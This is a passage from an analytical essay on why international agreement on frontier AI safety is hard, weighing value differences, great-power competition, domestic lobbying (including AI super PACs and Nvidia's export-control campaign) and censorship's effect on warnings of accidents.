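The Union's later conduct helps to separate these causes. In 2015 it let member states ban growing a crop that its scientists had approved, for reasons such as land use or the effect on rural life. Seventeen of the 28 used the new rules to keep modified maize out of all or most of their territory, so a favourable risk assessment had not been enough for them. The Union also reached settlements with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010 without either side changing its view of precaution, which shows that the governments could trade without resolving their disagreement over values.

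### What official texts mean by AI safety

Governments that call for "safe AI" may be asking for quite different things. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. In practice, this means preventing content that might undermine the state, according to *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025). Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech research centre, ranked China last of six major AI powers for protecting expression. For example, a Chinese technical standard, which Wasil and Durgin (2024) translated in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI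 risks and global governance*, requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. It also directs providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Union's charter, including democracy and the rule of law. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general models. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama object to the requirement that companies reduce "negative effects on society as a whole", which they think is vague enough to encourage them to remove lawful political speech. Chinese and European regulators may therefore both restrict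 what a chatbot can say, although Europeans can challenge the restrictions in an independent court.

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump's order of January 2025 made it policy to maintain American dominance in AI, and another in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and set up a task force to challenge state laws. In June 2025 his administration removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. American officials still worry about dangerous models, and the action plan of July 2025 provides for tests of whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. The administration treats these risks mainly as matters of national security, and it regards falling behind China as a danger too. In September 2026 Trump was still warning that regulation would help China, as the Associated Press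 reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

These policies conflict most over political speech, surveillance and how much to burden companies. They overlap on models that could help someone build a weapon or that escape human control, which are the dangers most likely to cross borders. But shared wording is weak evidence of agreement. All G20 members support fairness in AI, yet Roberts and colleagues note that China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. They contrast this with a European ban on facial recognition, though the final AI Act prohibits only some uses.

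### The Paris statement

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. France, India and China were among them, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but objected that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American government published no detailed explanation, so its reasons must be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that working with authoritarian regimes on AI was dangerous.

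Britain wanted more on the security risks, while the United States mainly feared restrictions on its companies. Two close allies turned down a text that China accepted. China's acceptance makes sense if it gave up very little by signing, since the statement was voluntary and imposed no limits on anyone. The split would be odd if the main division were between free and unfree states.

The American position had also changed quickly. In November 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from frontier AI, including from loss of control. Over the next 15 months Americans elected a government with a different view of regulation and of the race with China, but they did not adopt a new set of values.

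### China's action plan and its new organisation

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) in July, a few days after the White House published the American action plan. Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology through data centres, open-source software, shared data and training for developing countries. The plan would make the UN the main channel for global rules, with respect for national sovereignty, and it supports the UN's scientific panel on AI. The tenth point, on safety, proposes risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, testing, and sharing information about threats. The plan has no deadlines, inspections or limits on what anyone may build.

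Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that China was the first to ratify and that its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by then. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil, South Africa and Senegal. The list omits India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also includes no Western countries, and India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, expects none to join.

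According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the agreement aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. Members are to match suppliers of AI with buyers, train people and coordinate their technical standards. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and the functions he lists include no power to inspect laboratories or data centres.

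The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so Magliveras warns that the organization could start as little more than an arrangement between two states. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Most of these countries have no vote in the Western-led bodies, so the organization answers a complaint about who makes the rules. But so far it offers little to a government worried about what happens inside Chinese or American laboratories.

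### Authoritarian international law

Some Western critics see the organisation as a way to export censorship. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama urge democracies to look for anti-democratic values in China's proposals and to offer an alternative based on free expression. *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), by the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, provides a more exact way to judge such claims. It defines authoritarian international law as rules, practices and legal rhetoric designed to help authoritarian governments survive or extend their reach. A treaty does not qualify just because autocracies signed it. Most international law is neutral between types of government, and some of it, such as election monitoring, is designed to protect democracy.

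Ginsburg assumes that all leaders want to stay in office. A democratic leader must satisfy a large part of the electorate, and voters can follow what the government does fairly easily. An authoritarian leader depends on a smaller group and must manage what everyone else knows. Ginsburg therefore expects authoritarian governments to prefer loose cooperation, negotiation rather than courts, and strong protection of sovereignty. They find economic agreements more useful than rules that limit their freedom in politics or security.

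The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members include China, Russia and several Central Asian states, is one of his main examples. Since 2001 its members have promised to help one another against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough to cover peaceful opponents. The group has since issued a declaration on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. The declaration names the leaders of nine members but not the leader of India, which is also a member.

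WAICO's founding agreement looks mostly neutral by Ginsburg's definition. Its emphasis on sovereignty and state-led cooperation fits what he expects of autocracies, but poor democracies also want cheap AI and a say in the rules. That judgement would change if WAICO adopted technical standards that built in political censorship, or helped members track one another's dissidents.

His theory is more troubling for agreements on dangerous technology than for WAICO. If a government stays in power partly by controlling information, it has reason to resist free reporting by its scientists and surprise visits by foreigners, even when it wants the danger removed. Here a difference in political systems does obstruct agreement, and better translation or a more representative forum will not remove that obstacle.

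### What the public thinks

In surveys, people in different countries differ widely in how they feel about AI, but less in whether they think it needs rules. If national values caused most of the disagreement, surveys might instead show publics that want opposite things.

The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, including more than 28,000 people outside the United States. The survey did not cover China or Russia. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans, though all three countries are democracies. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 percent trusted the European Union,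 37 percent trusted the United States, and 27 percent trusted China.

A larger study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG did include China. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Across all the countries, 70 percent thought AI needed regulation, though they may want very different regulations.

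The contrast between China and the West was sharper in a poll of about 5,000 people in five countries that the public relations firm Edelman published in November 2025. In China, 87 percent said they trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in the United Kingdom and 32 percent in the United States.

Chinese survey respondents may not feel free to say what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured this for a more sensitive subject, support for the Communist Party. When they asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support. They also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and only some of the lists include the sensitive statement. Comparing the average counts for the two kinds of list allowed them to estimate support without learning any one person's answer,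 and this estimate was between 50 and 70 percent.

People can probably speak more safely about their trust in AI than about their trust in the party, though the government promotes AI heavily. Even if fear inflated the Chinese figure by 40 points, the true figure would be 47 percent, still above those of the three Western countries. Brazil's high figure also suggests that much of the optimism is real and common in countries where people expect to gain from economic growth. But a list experiment cannot correct for what people never hear, and someone who reads few reports of AI failures may sincerely trust it. Surveys in countries with restricted speech can therefore show broad differences in mood, but they are poor evidence of what citizens would think after an open debate, and worse evidence of whether they approve of their government's policy.

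### Misunderstanding, competition or values

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that people often mistake misunderstandings between East Asia and the West for fundamental disagreements about values. Few Western researchers read Chinese, and translators cover only some important documents. One of their examples is China's social credit system, which Western media often described as a single score for every citizen when it was a collection of separate blacklists and local schemes. They also argue that states can agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. To build trust, they recommend more translation, exchanges of researchers and joint projects.

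Wasil and Durgin's collection of public statements supports part of this argument. Scientists at leading Chinese universities warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and of systems that harm people to protect themselves. American experts told Congress much the same. But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in both countries, not how common they are. It also doesn't show whether officials act on them. The Chinese standard they translated shows that some of the differences are real. It includes "core socialist values" as a safety requirement, which an American would not accept however well the phrase was translated.

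Roberts and colleagues put more weight on competition and weak institutions. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no higher authority can assure them that rivals will keep their promises. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that these controls undermined cooperation. International bodies might reduce the mistrust, but many have overlapping mandates and little power. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By 2023 fewer than a quarter were working with the agency to implement it, and the rest faced no penalty.

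Their best evidence against a simple clash of values is that the G7, a group of rich democracies, also struggled to agree on what kind of international rules to write. They still consider AI policy more value-laden than climate policy, and they list disagreement over priorities among the obstacles. Their argument draws on examples and theories of international relations, so it cannot show how much each cause contributes.

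Chinese institutions tend to favour an explanation based on competition and inequality. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report that ÓhÉigeartaigh led with the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, attributes the fragmentation of AI governance to gaps in development, capacity and priorities, and criticises export controls. The conference is based in Beijing, and many of the contributors work for Chinese companies or state bodies. The explanation may still be right, but it leaves out what a government might lose at home by letting outsiders look inside its laboratories.

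In the Inquirer column *AI's greatest risk* (2025), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that governments compete to define the risk in ways that suit them. According to the scholar, America stresses frontier models because its companies build them, Europe stresses ethics because it is good at regulation, and China stresses the common good because it wants a larger role. The scholar considers a single framework "neither achievable nor necessary" and thinks countries should try different systems and see which work. The description of America already fits its present government poorly, since Vance was dismissive of safety talk in Paris.

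Countries can sensibly try different rules for harms that stay mostly within their borders, such as those from unfair hiring software, because each country bears the results of its own choice and can learn from the others. This works poorly for weakest-link problems such as engineered viruses or AI that escapes human control, where one careless country can endanger the rest. States need shared minimum rules for these dangers, though they can keep their own rules on everything else.

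Differences in values probably account for less than half of the present deadlock over frontier AI. They explain much of why there is no common code on speech, surveillance or privacy, and why closed states resist independent scrutiny, but much less of why no agreement limits the most dangerous systems. The American position changed between Bletchley and Paris with a change of government, two allies refused the same text for different reasons, and experts in rival countries describe similar catastrophes. Competition and different estimates of the danger explain these facts better. By November 2026 the United States and China had set up a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel, as Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* notes, without settling any of their differences over political speech.

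Values also have an indirect effect, since a government may fear losing the race mainly because of what the winner believes. If American officials expect a Chinese lead to spread censorship, or Chinese officials expect an American lead to threaten the party's rule, each will value winning more and accept more risk to win. In Fearon's terms, this raises the gain from cheating, even if both governments want the same safety rule.

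## Who gains when there is no agreement

Two governments that want the same safety rule may still fail to adopt it, because vested interests in each country would lose from it. A limit on data centres reduces chip makers' sales, and a ban on nuclear tests takes work away from weapons laboratories. The economist Mancur Olson explained how a few companies or officials can sway a whole country's choice.

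### Small groups with much to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that a shared interest is not enough to make people act together. Members of a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they help pay for it, and each member's contribution barely changes the outcome. In a small group, one member may have so much at stake that they would gain even if they paid for everything.

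Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 200 million citizens, for a net gain to the country of $10 billion. A $50 million campaign against the rule would lower its chance of passing by five percentage points. That reduction would be worth $100 million to each company (5 percent of $2 billion), so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Two million citizens could match that spending by giving $25 each. But if their money raised the rule's chance of passing by five points, each gift would account for only a two-millionth of that increase, which is worth far less than a cent to the giver.

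Olson knew that large groups sometimes organise. Trade unions and professional associations attract members by offering services that outsiders don't get. People also give to causes because they think it is right, a motive Olson's calculation leaves out. Support for rules against rare catastrophes is even harder to organise, because many of the people they would protect live abroad or are not yet born, and can neither vote nor donate.

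### Deals that cannot pass at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with other governments at one level and, at the other, needs the consent of people at home, who may include legislators, ministries, companies, unions and voters. Putnam called this consent ratification, whether or not it involves a vote, and called the set of deals that could obtain it a win-set. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

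Fearon's scale describes a deal by the share of the benefit that goes to state 1. Suppose state 1's domestic coalition accepts any share of at least 0.4, and state 2's accepts any deal that gives state 1 at most 0.7. Any deal from 0.4 to 0.7 can then pass. If a lobby in state 1 blocks deals below 0.6, only those from 0.6 to 0.7 remain. If a lobby in state 2 then blocks deals above 0.5, no deal can pass, although both leaders may still want one.

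A lobby at home can also strengthen a negotiator by ruling out the deals that are worst for their state, as state 1's lobby does in the example. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that a treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Other governments may find it hard to tell a real constraint from a bargaining tactic.

Putnam distinguished between a government that breaks its word because it gains from it and one that cannot deliver what it promised. He called the second case involuntary defection. Better monitoring and harsher penalties do little to prevent it, because the leader who signed already wants to comply.

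The ban on all nuclear tests met this obstacle in the United States. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, after his administration had promised the weapons laboratories an expensive programme of simulations and experiments to replace testing. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 19 more votes to reach two-thirds. The laboratories' directors had told senators that they could not yet guarantee that the new methods would be good enough. Party rivalry and doubts about detecting small foreign tests also mattered, so the vote does not show how much influence the laboratories had.

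Domestic groups can help an agreement too. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to end its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not have won without the foreign pressure. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, let other leaders push him into a policy he privately favoured.

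### Free riders abroad or losers at home

Olson's argument and the usual theory of climate treaties both start from free riding, which means leaving others to provide a shared benefit. The usual theory applies this idea to states. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued that researchers had accepted this account of climate policy on weak evidence, and that conflicts within countries between those who gain and those who lose explain the record at least as well.

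They drew on statistics, archives and interviews with officials. If fear of free riders were the main obstacle, they reasoned, governments would match one another's efforts and do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found neither pattern. Finland, Sweden and Norway, for instance, introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The European Union started its carbon market in 2005, even though the United States had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001.

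Some cases fit both explanations. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Senators were objecting to free riders. Coal, oil and car companies were also campaigning against the treaty then being negotiated, and they made the same objection.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of collective action do not make either prediction, so the missing patterns are not evidence for or against free riding. A simple example supports them. A selfish country cuts its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne would do within its borders, so it makes some cuts without any treaty. If a tonne does the same damage however much other countries emit, the country has no reason to adjust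 its emissions in response to theirs. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answered that evidence for free riding was still missing.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, found a prediction that the standard model does make. A country with more people suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so even a selfish government should charge more for them. If countries are otherwise alike, a selfish government sets a carbon price of

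*price* = *population* × *damage to one person from one more tonne*.

In the model, damage per person is the same everywhere, so a country with ten times as many people should have ten times the carbon price. A government that cared equally about people everywhere would set the same price regardless of its country's population. Schmidt and colleagues compared the prediction with each country's 2020 carbon price, averaged over all its emissions.

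| | Population | Carbon price per tonne | Predicted price, if Sweden = 1 | Actual price, if Sweden = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | $0.73 | 33 | 0.01 |
| Japan | 126 million | $1.93 | 13 | 0.03 |
| Sweden | 10 million | $67.40 | 1 | 1 |

These countries rank in the opposite order to the one predicted. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relation between population and carbon price. Among the countries that had a carbon price, they still found none after controlling for income, fossil fuel dependence, quality of government and expected climate damage.

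The test is better than looking for reciprocity, but it has gaps. A carbon price leaves out subsidies and regulations, which the United States has used more. European countries also set much of their climate policy together, so Sweden, a country of ten million, is not acting alone. Evidence against free riding is also not necessarily evidence for domestic conflict, since a government might have a low carbon price because voters know little about the climate. The paper's best direct evidence is a survey it cites, in which climate negotiators and scientists most often named opposition from special interests as an important obstacle.

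Experiments suggest that other countries' actions affect voters' support for climate policy. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Support was 53 percent if only their own country introduced it and 59 percent if other major economies did so too. Support did not rise when respondents read that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, found that in ten large emitting countries a foreign pledge increased support for stronger policy only if the pledge did not depend on others acting.

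Governments' pledges are harder to interpret. According to *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, other countries' promised cuts under the Paris Agreement total 2.5 to 10.8 times the American cuts. American pledges may encourage others, but this ratio isn't enough to show it. The rest of the world produces most emissions, so the ratio could be well above one even if no country responded to American pledges.

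Aklin and Mildenberger have probably shown that researchers gave free riding too much weight in climate policy, though not that it is unimportant. If the same is true of dangerous technology, negotiators should worry less about catching other countries that cheat and more about compensating or outvoting the groups at home that would lose out. A willing country could also act without waiting for a treaty.

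This applies less well to AI than to climate. Cutting emissions alone costs a country money but doesn't make it easier to attack, whereas holding back alone on frontier AI may leave it behind a military rival. Fear of what others will do is therefore more reasonable for AI, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that oppose rules for other reasons. If China accepted a limit that others could check, opposition based on fear of China should weaken, while opposition based on profit should continue with a different argument, which would help distinguish the two.

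### The money behind AI

By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, mainly on data centres and their equipment and energy. If a treaty made 1 percent of that spending worthless, the loss would be more than $30 billion.

Political influence costs little by comparison. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million. The money went to industry-backed groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. There were very few donors, as Olson would have expected.

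The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million himself, and that the company gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

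Support for rules can be self-interested too, because a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, and the company denied it.

Lobbying continues between elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on it in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. These figures include lobbying on contracts, tax and other matters, so they do not measure opposition to safety rules.

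Some of the most effective persuasion happens in person. In April 2025 the American government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and took his case directly to President Trump. The government reversed the decision in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. That month Congress also dropped a proposal from its defence bill that Nvidia had opposed. It would have required chip makers to serve American customers first.

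Huang argued that the controls gave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to catch up. Trump also wanted a trade truce with China, so the sequence does not prove that Nvidia's campaign changed the policy. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips, had an interest in the opposite result and reportedly supported the proposal to put American customers first. Nvidia did not rely on heavy spending, since Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

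### The industry's case for lighter rules

A company can profit from an argument that is also correct. AI developers object that fifty states could write fifty different laws, and that a start-up would struggle to follow them all. Existing laws already punish fraud, negligence and the sale of dangerous products, whether a person or an AI designed them. Rules written before anyone understands a technology may require the wrong precautions and be hard to repeal. Delay also has victims, such as patients who would have lived if AI had helped find a drug sooner, though nobody can identify them afterwards.

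Some evidence suggests that technology rules suppress new products. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been misusing people's data, so losing them may not have harmed the public.

These arguments are stronger against broad rules that cover every business using AI than against limits on the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. New York's RAISE Act covers only large developers, and Leading the Future tried to punish one of the legislators who wrote it. The argument against fifty sets of state laws also supports one good national law, which a treaty would need in order to take effect. If the federal government overrode state laws without replacing them, it would have less to offer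 other countries.

The argument about China is the hardest to dismiss. If American companies hold back and Chinese ones don't, the world may end up with the same dangerous systems under a less accountable government. But this is an argument against holding back alone, and for an agreement that binds both countries. A company that also uses it to oppose such an agreement has to explain why racing would be safer.

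### Ministries, state firms and armies

Governments often share the interests of the companies they regulate. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states tend to rely on powerful corporations rather than restrain them, because the companies add to national power. She cites the United States, which preferred exploiting its companies' dominance of the internet for surveillance to regulating the internet with other countries. She does not test this position, but it helps explain why vested interests persist where lobbying is illegal or the state owns the companies.

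Ratification in Putnam's sense also takes place in governments that do not answer to voters. His example is the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited Japanese warships. Many officers read Japan's constitution as giving the armed forces a special say over the treaty, but the government ratified it against the wishes of much of the navy. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, who later died of his wounds, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

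The Soviet biological weapons programme grew partly because scientists wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen behind because the authorities had suppressed genetics for decades. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who soon became vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to use the new techniques of genetic engineering for weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe his role in their history of the programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and about a year later its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on such weapons. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later put its staff at about 30,000. Ovchinnikov did not create the programme alone, since the armed forces wanted the weapons for their own reasons, but he and his colleagues gained laboratories, posts and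 influence from work their country had promised not to do.

China's state companies can also gain from breaking a national promise. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but around 1995 a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the machines that enrich uranium. The sale was worth only about $70,000, little compared with the trouble it caused with Washington. American officials found no proof that China's leaders had approved it, and they imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were outside international inspection, and it issued rules on nuclear exports the following year. Outsiders could not tell whether the leaders had known about the sale and denied it (voluntary defection) or the company had acted alone (involuntary defection), and the two problems have different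 remedies.

Local governments also have their own interests. In late 2014 Beijing gave China's provinces the power to approve coal power plants, which bring investment and jobs. The economists Mengjia Ren, Lee Branstetter and their co-authors found that approvals rose to about three times the earlier rate, and that provinces with larger coal industries tended to approve more. At the time, national leaders were promising to limit the growth of emissions.

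Similar groups could resist an agreement on AI. Chinese cities compete to attract AI companies with subsidised computing power. China's chip makers benefit when American controls keep Nvidia out of their home market, so a bargain that lifted the controls in exchange for limits on training could hurt Huawei as well as Chinese laboratories. That these groups might resist is an inference from their interests, and there is little public evidence of how much they influence China's negotiators.

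### Lobbying in the open and in secret

American voters could learn who was paying for AI campaigns, and many disliked it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On the same day, Stan reports, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

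Voters can therefore overcome the disadvantage that Olson described when they care enough about an issue and can see who is on the other side. But election results are a poor measure of influence. Spending records don't show when a legislator drops a bill for fear of becoming the next target. And many voters were angry about electricity prices and jobs, which doesn't mean they would support a treaty on frontier AI.

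Freedom of speech protects the lobby as well as its opponents. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of free speech covers independent political spending by corporations. Disclosure of political spending is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group believes breaks the disclosure rules.

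An interest group inside a closed state needs to persuade far fewer people than one in an open state, and nobody outside the government can argue against it. In principle, the ruler can overrule a ministry more quickly than an American president can win over the Senate, but he may depend on that ministry to tell him what it is doing. During the first SALT talks, a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss the details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, who were not supposed to know them.

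Foreign governments face a similar difficulty when they negotiate with a closed state, because they may not know which ministry or general has to agree until a deal fails. In the United States, by contrast, they can count the likely votes in the Senate and read companies' objections in the newspapers. Without such information, they risk offering concessions to officials who cannot deliver what they promise, or mistaking a dispute inside the government for bad faith.

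## How restrictions on speech hide accidents and early warnings

A closed state can hide a dangerous accident, just as it can hide a quarrel between its ministries, and its own leaders may be slow to hear of the accident. The first person to notice a fault is usually a doctor, an operator or an engineer, who tells a manager. The manager tells a local official, who tells a ministry, which may inform the national leadership and other governments. Fear can stop the warning at any point, because the worker could lose their job if the warning is wrong, and the manager and the official may be held responsible for the fault.

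A free press gives the warning a second route. If four people stand between the worker and the national leadership, and each passes on bad news 60 percent of the time, only about 13 percent of warnings get through. If a journalist also has a 50 percent chance of hearing about the fault and publishing it, the figure rises to about 56 percent. It probably rises further, because officials who expect to read about a fault in the newspaper have good reason to report it first.

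### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine, and he gave two reasons. Leaders who face elections and critical newspapers expect to lose office if people starve, so they try hard to prevent famine. Newspapers also alert the national government to failed harvests that local officials would prefer to hide.

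Sen compared India with China. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943 since it became independent. In China, famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961, though estimates vary widely. Local officials had competed to report record harvests, and censorship kept newspapers from contradicting them. This helped mislead the government itself, which, according to Sen, at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

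India and China differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the press. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess provided a better test by comparing Indian states, which share a constitution. They found that after a poor harvest, governments gave out more food in states where more people read newspapers.

The press is less effective against harm that is slow or routine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to as many extra deaths about every eight years as the Chinese famine had. Few of those deaths made the news. Free reporting should therefore help most with visible disasters, such as an explosion or an outbreak, and less with a danger that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI system escaping human control.

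### Why rulers suppress reports they need

If censorship misleads rulers, they need a strong reason to keep it. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled how a dictator decides how much media freedom to allow. The dictator depends on subordinates who may be lazy or corrupt, and free media would reveal which ones to dismiss. But citizens would read the same reports, learn how badly the country is run and perhaps revolt. The dictator could ask the secret police for information instead, but they may collude with the officials they are supposed to watch.

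In a simplified example with invented numbers, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a subordinate hides a serious fault. Free reporting raises the chance of catching the fault in time from 30 to 80 percent. If an accident would be a loss of 60 to the ruler, free reporting is worth 3 a year to the ruler (0.1 × 0.5 × 60). But if it also adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of losing power, and the ruler values power at 400, the expected loss is 4 a year (0.01 × 400), so the ruler censors.

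Suppose the accident would also cost other countries 600. Free reporting would then be worth 33 a year to the world, but the ruler's calculation would stay the same. Censorship can therefore be a collective action problem too, because the censoring government gets the political benefit while foreigners bear part of the risk.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin expected rulers with plenty of oil to allow less press freedom, since oil brings in money even when officials are incompetent. Their data on many countries fitted this prediction, especially in autocracies. China fits less well because it depends on competent officials and companies far more than an oil state does, yet ranks near the bottom for press freedom. Its government may get some of the information it needs in other ways, including by reading online posts before removing them.

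There is also evidence that rulers have reason to fear publishing bad economic news. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2015) starts from the problem that protesters are safe only if many others turn out. People may know from their own lives that the economy is doing badly without knowing whether others agree. When the government publishes bad figures, they learn that others have seen the same news.

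Hollyer and colleagues measured disclosure by recording which of 240 economic variables each of 125 countries had reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure was associated with a 40 to 50 percent higher risk that an autocratic regime would fall to a revolt or give way to democracy. This estimate is uncertain because only about 30 regimes fell in these ways, and it is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. The link between disclosure and strikes and demonstrations is more certain. Hollyer and colleagues do not claim to have proved that disclosure causes unrest.

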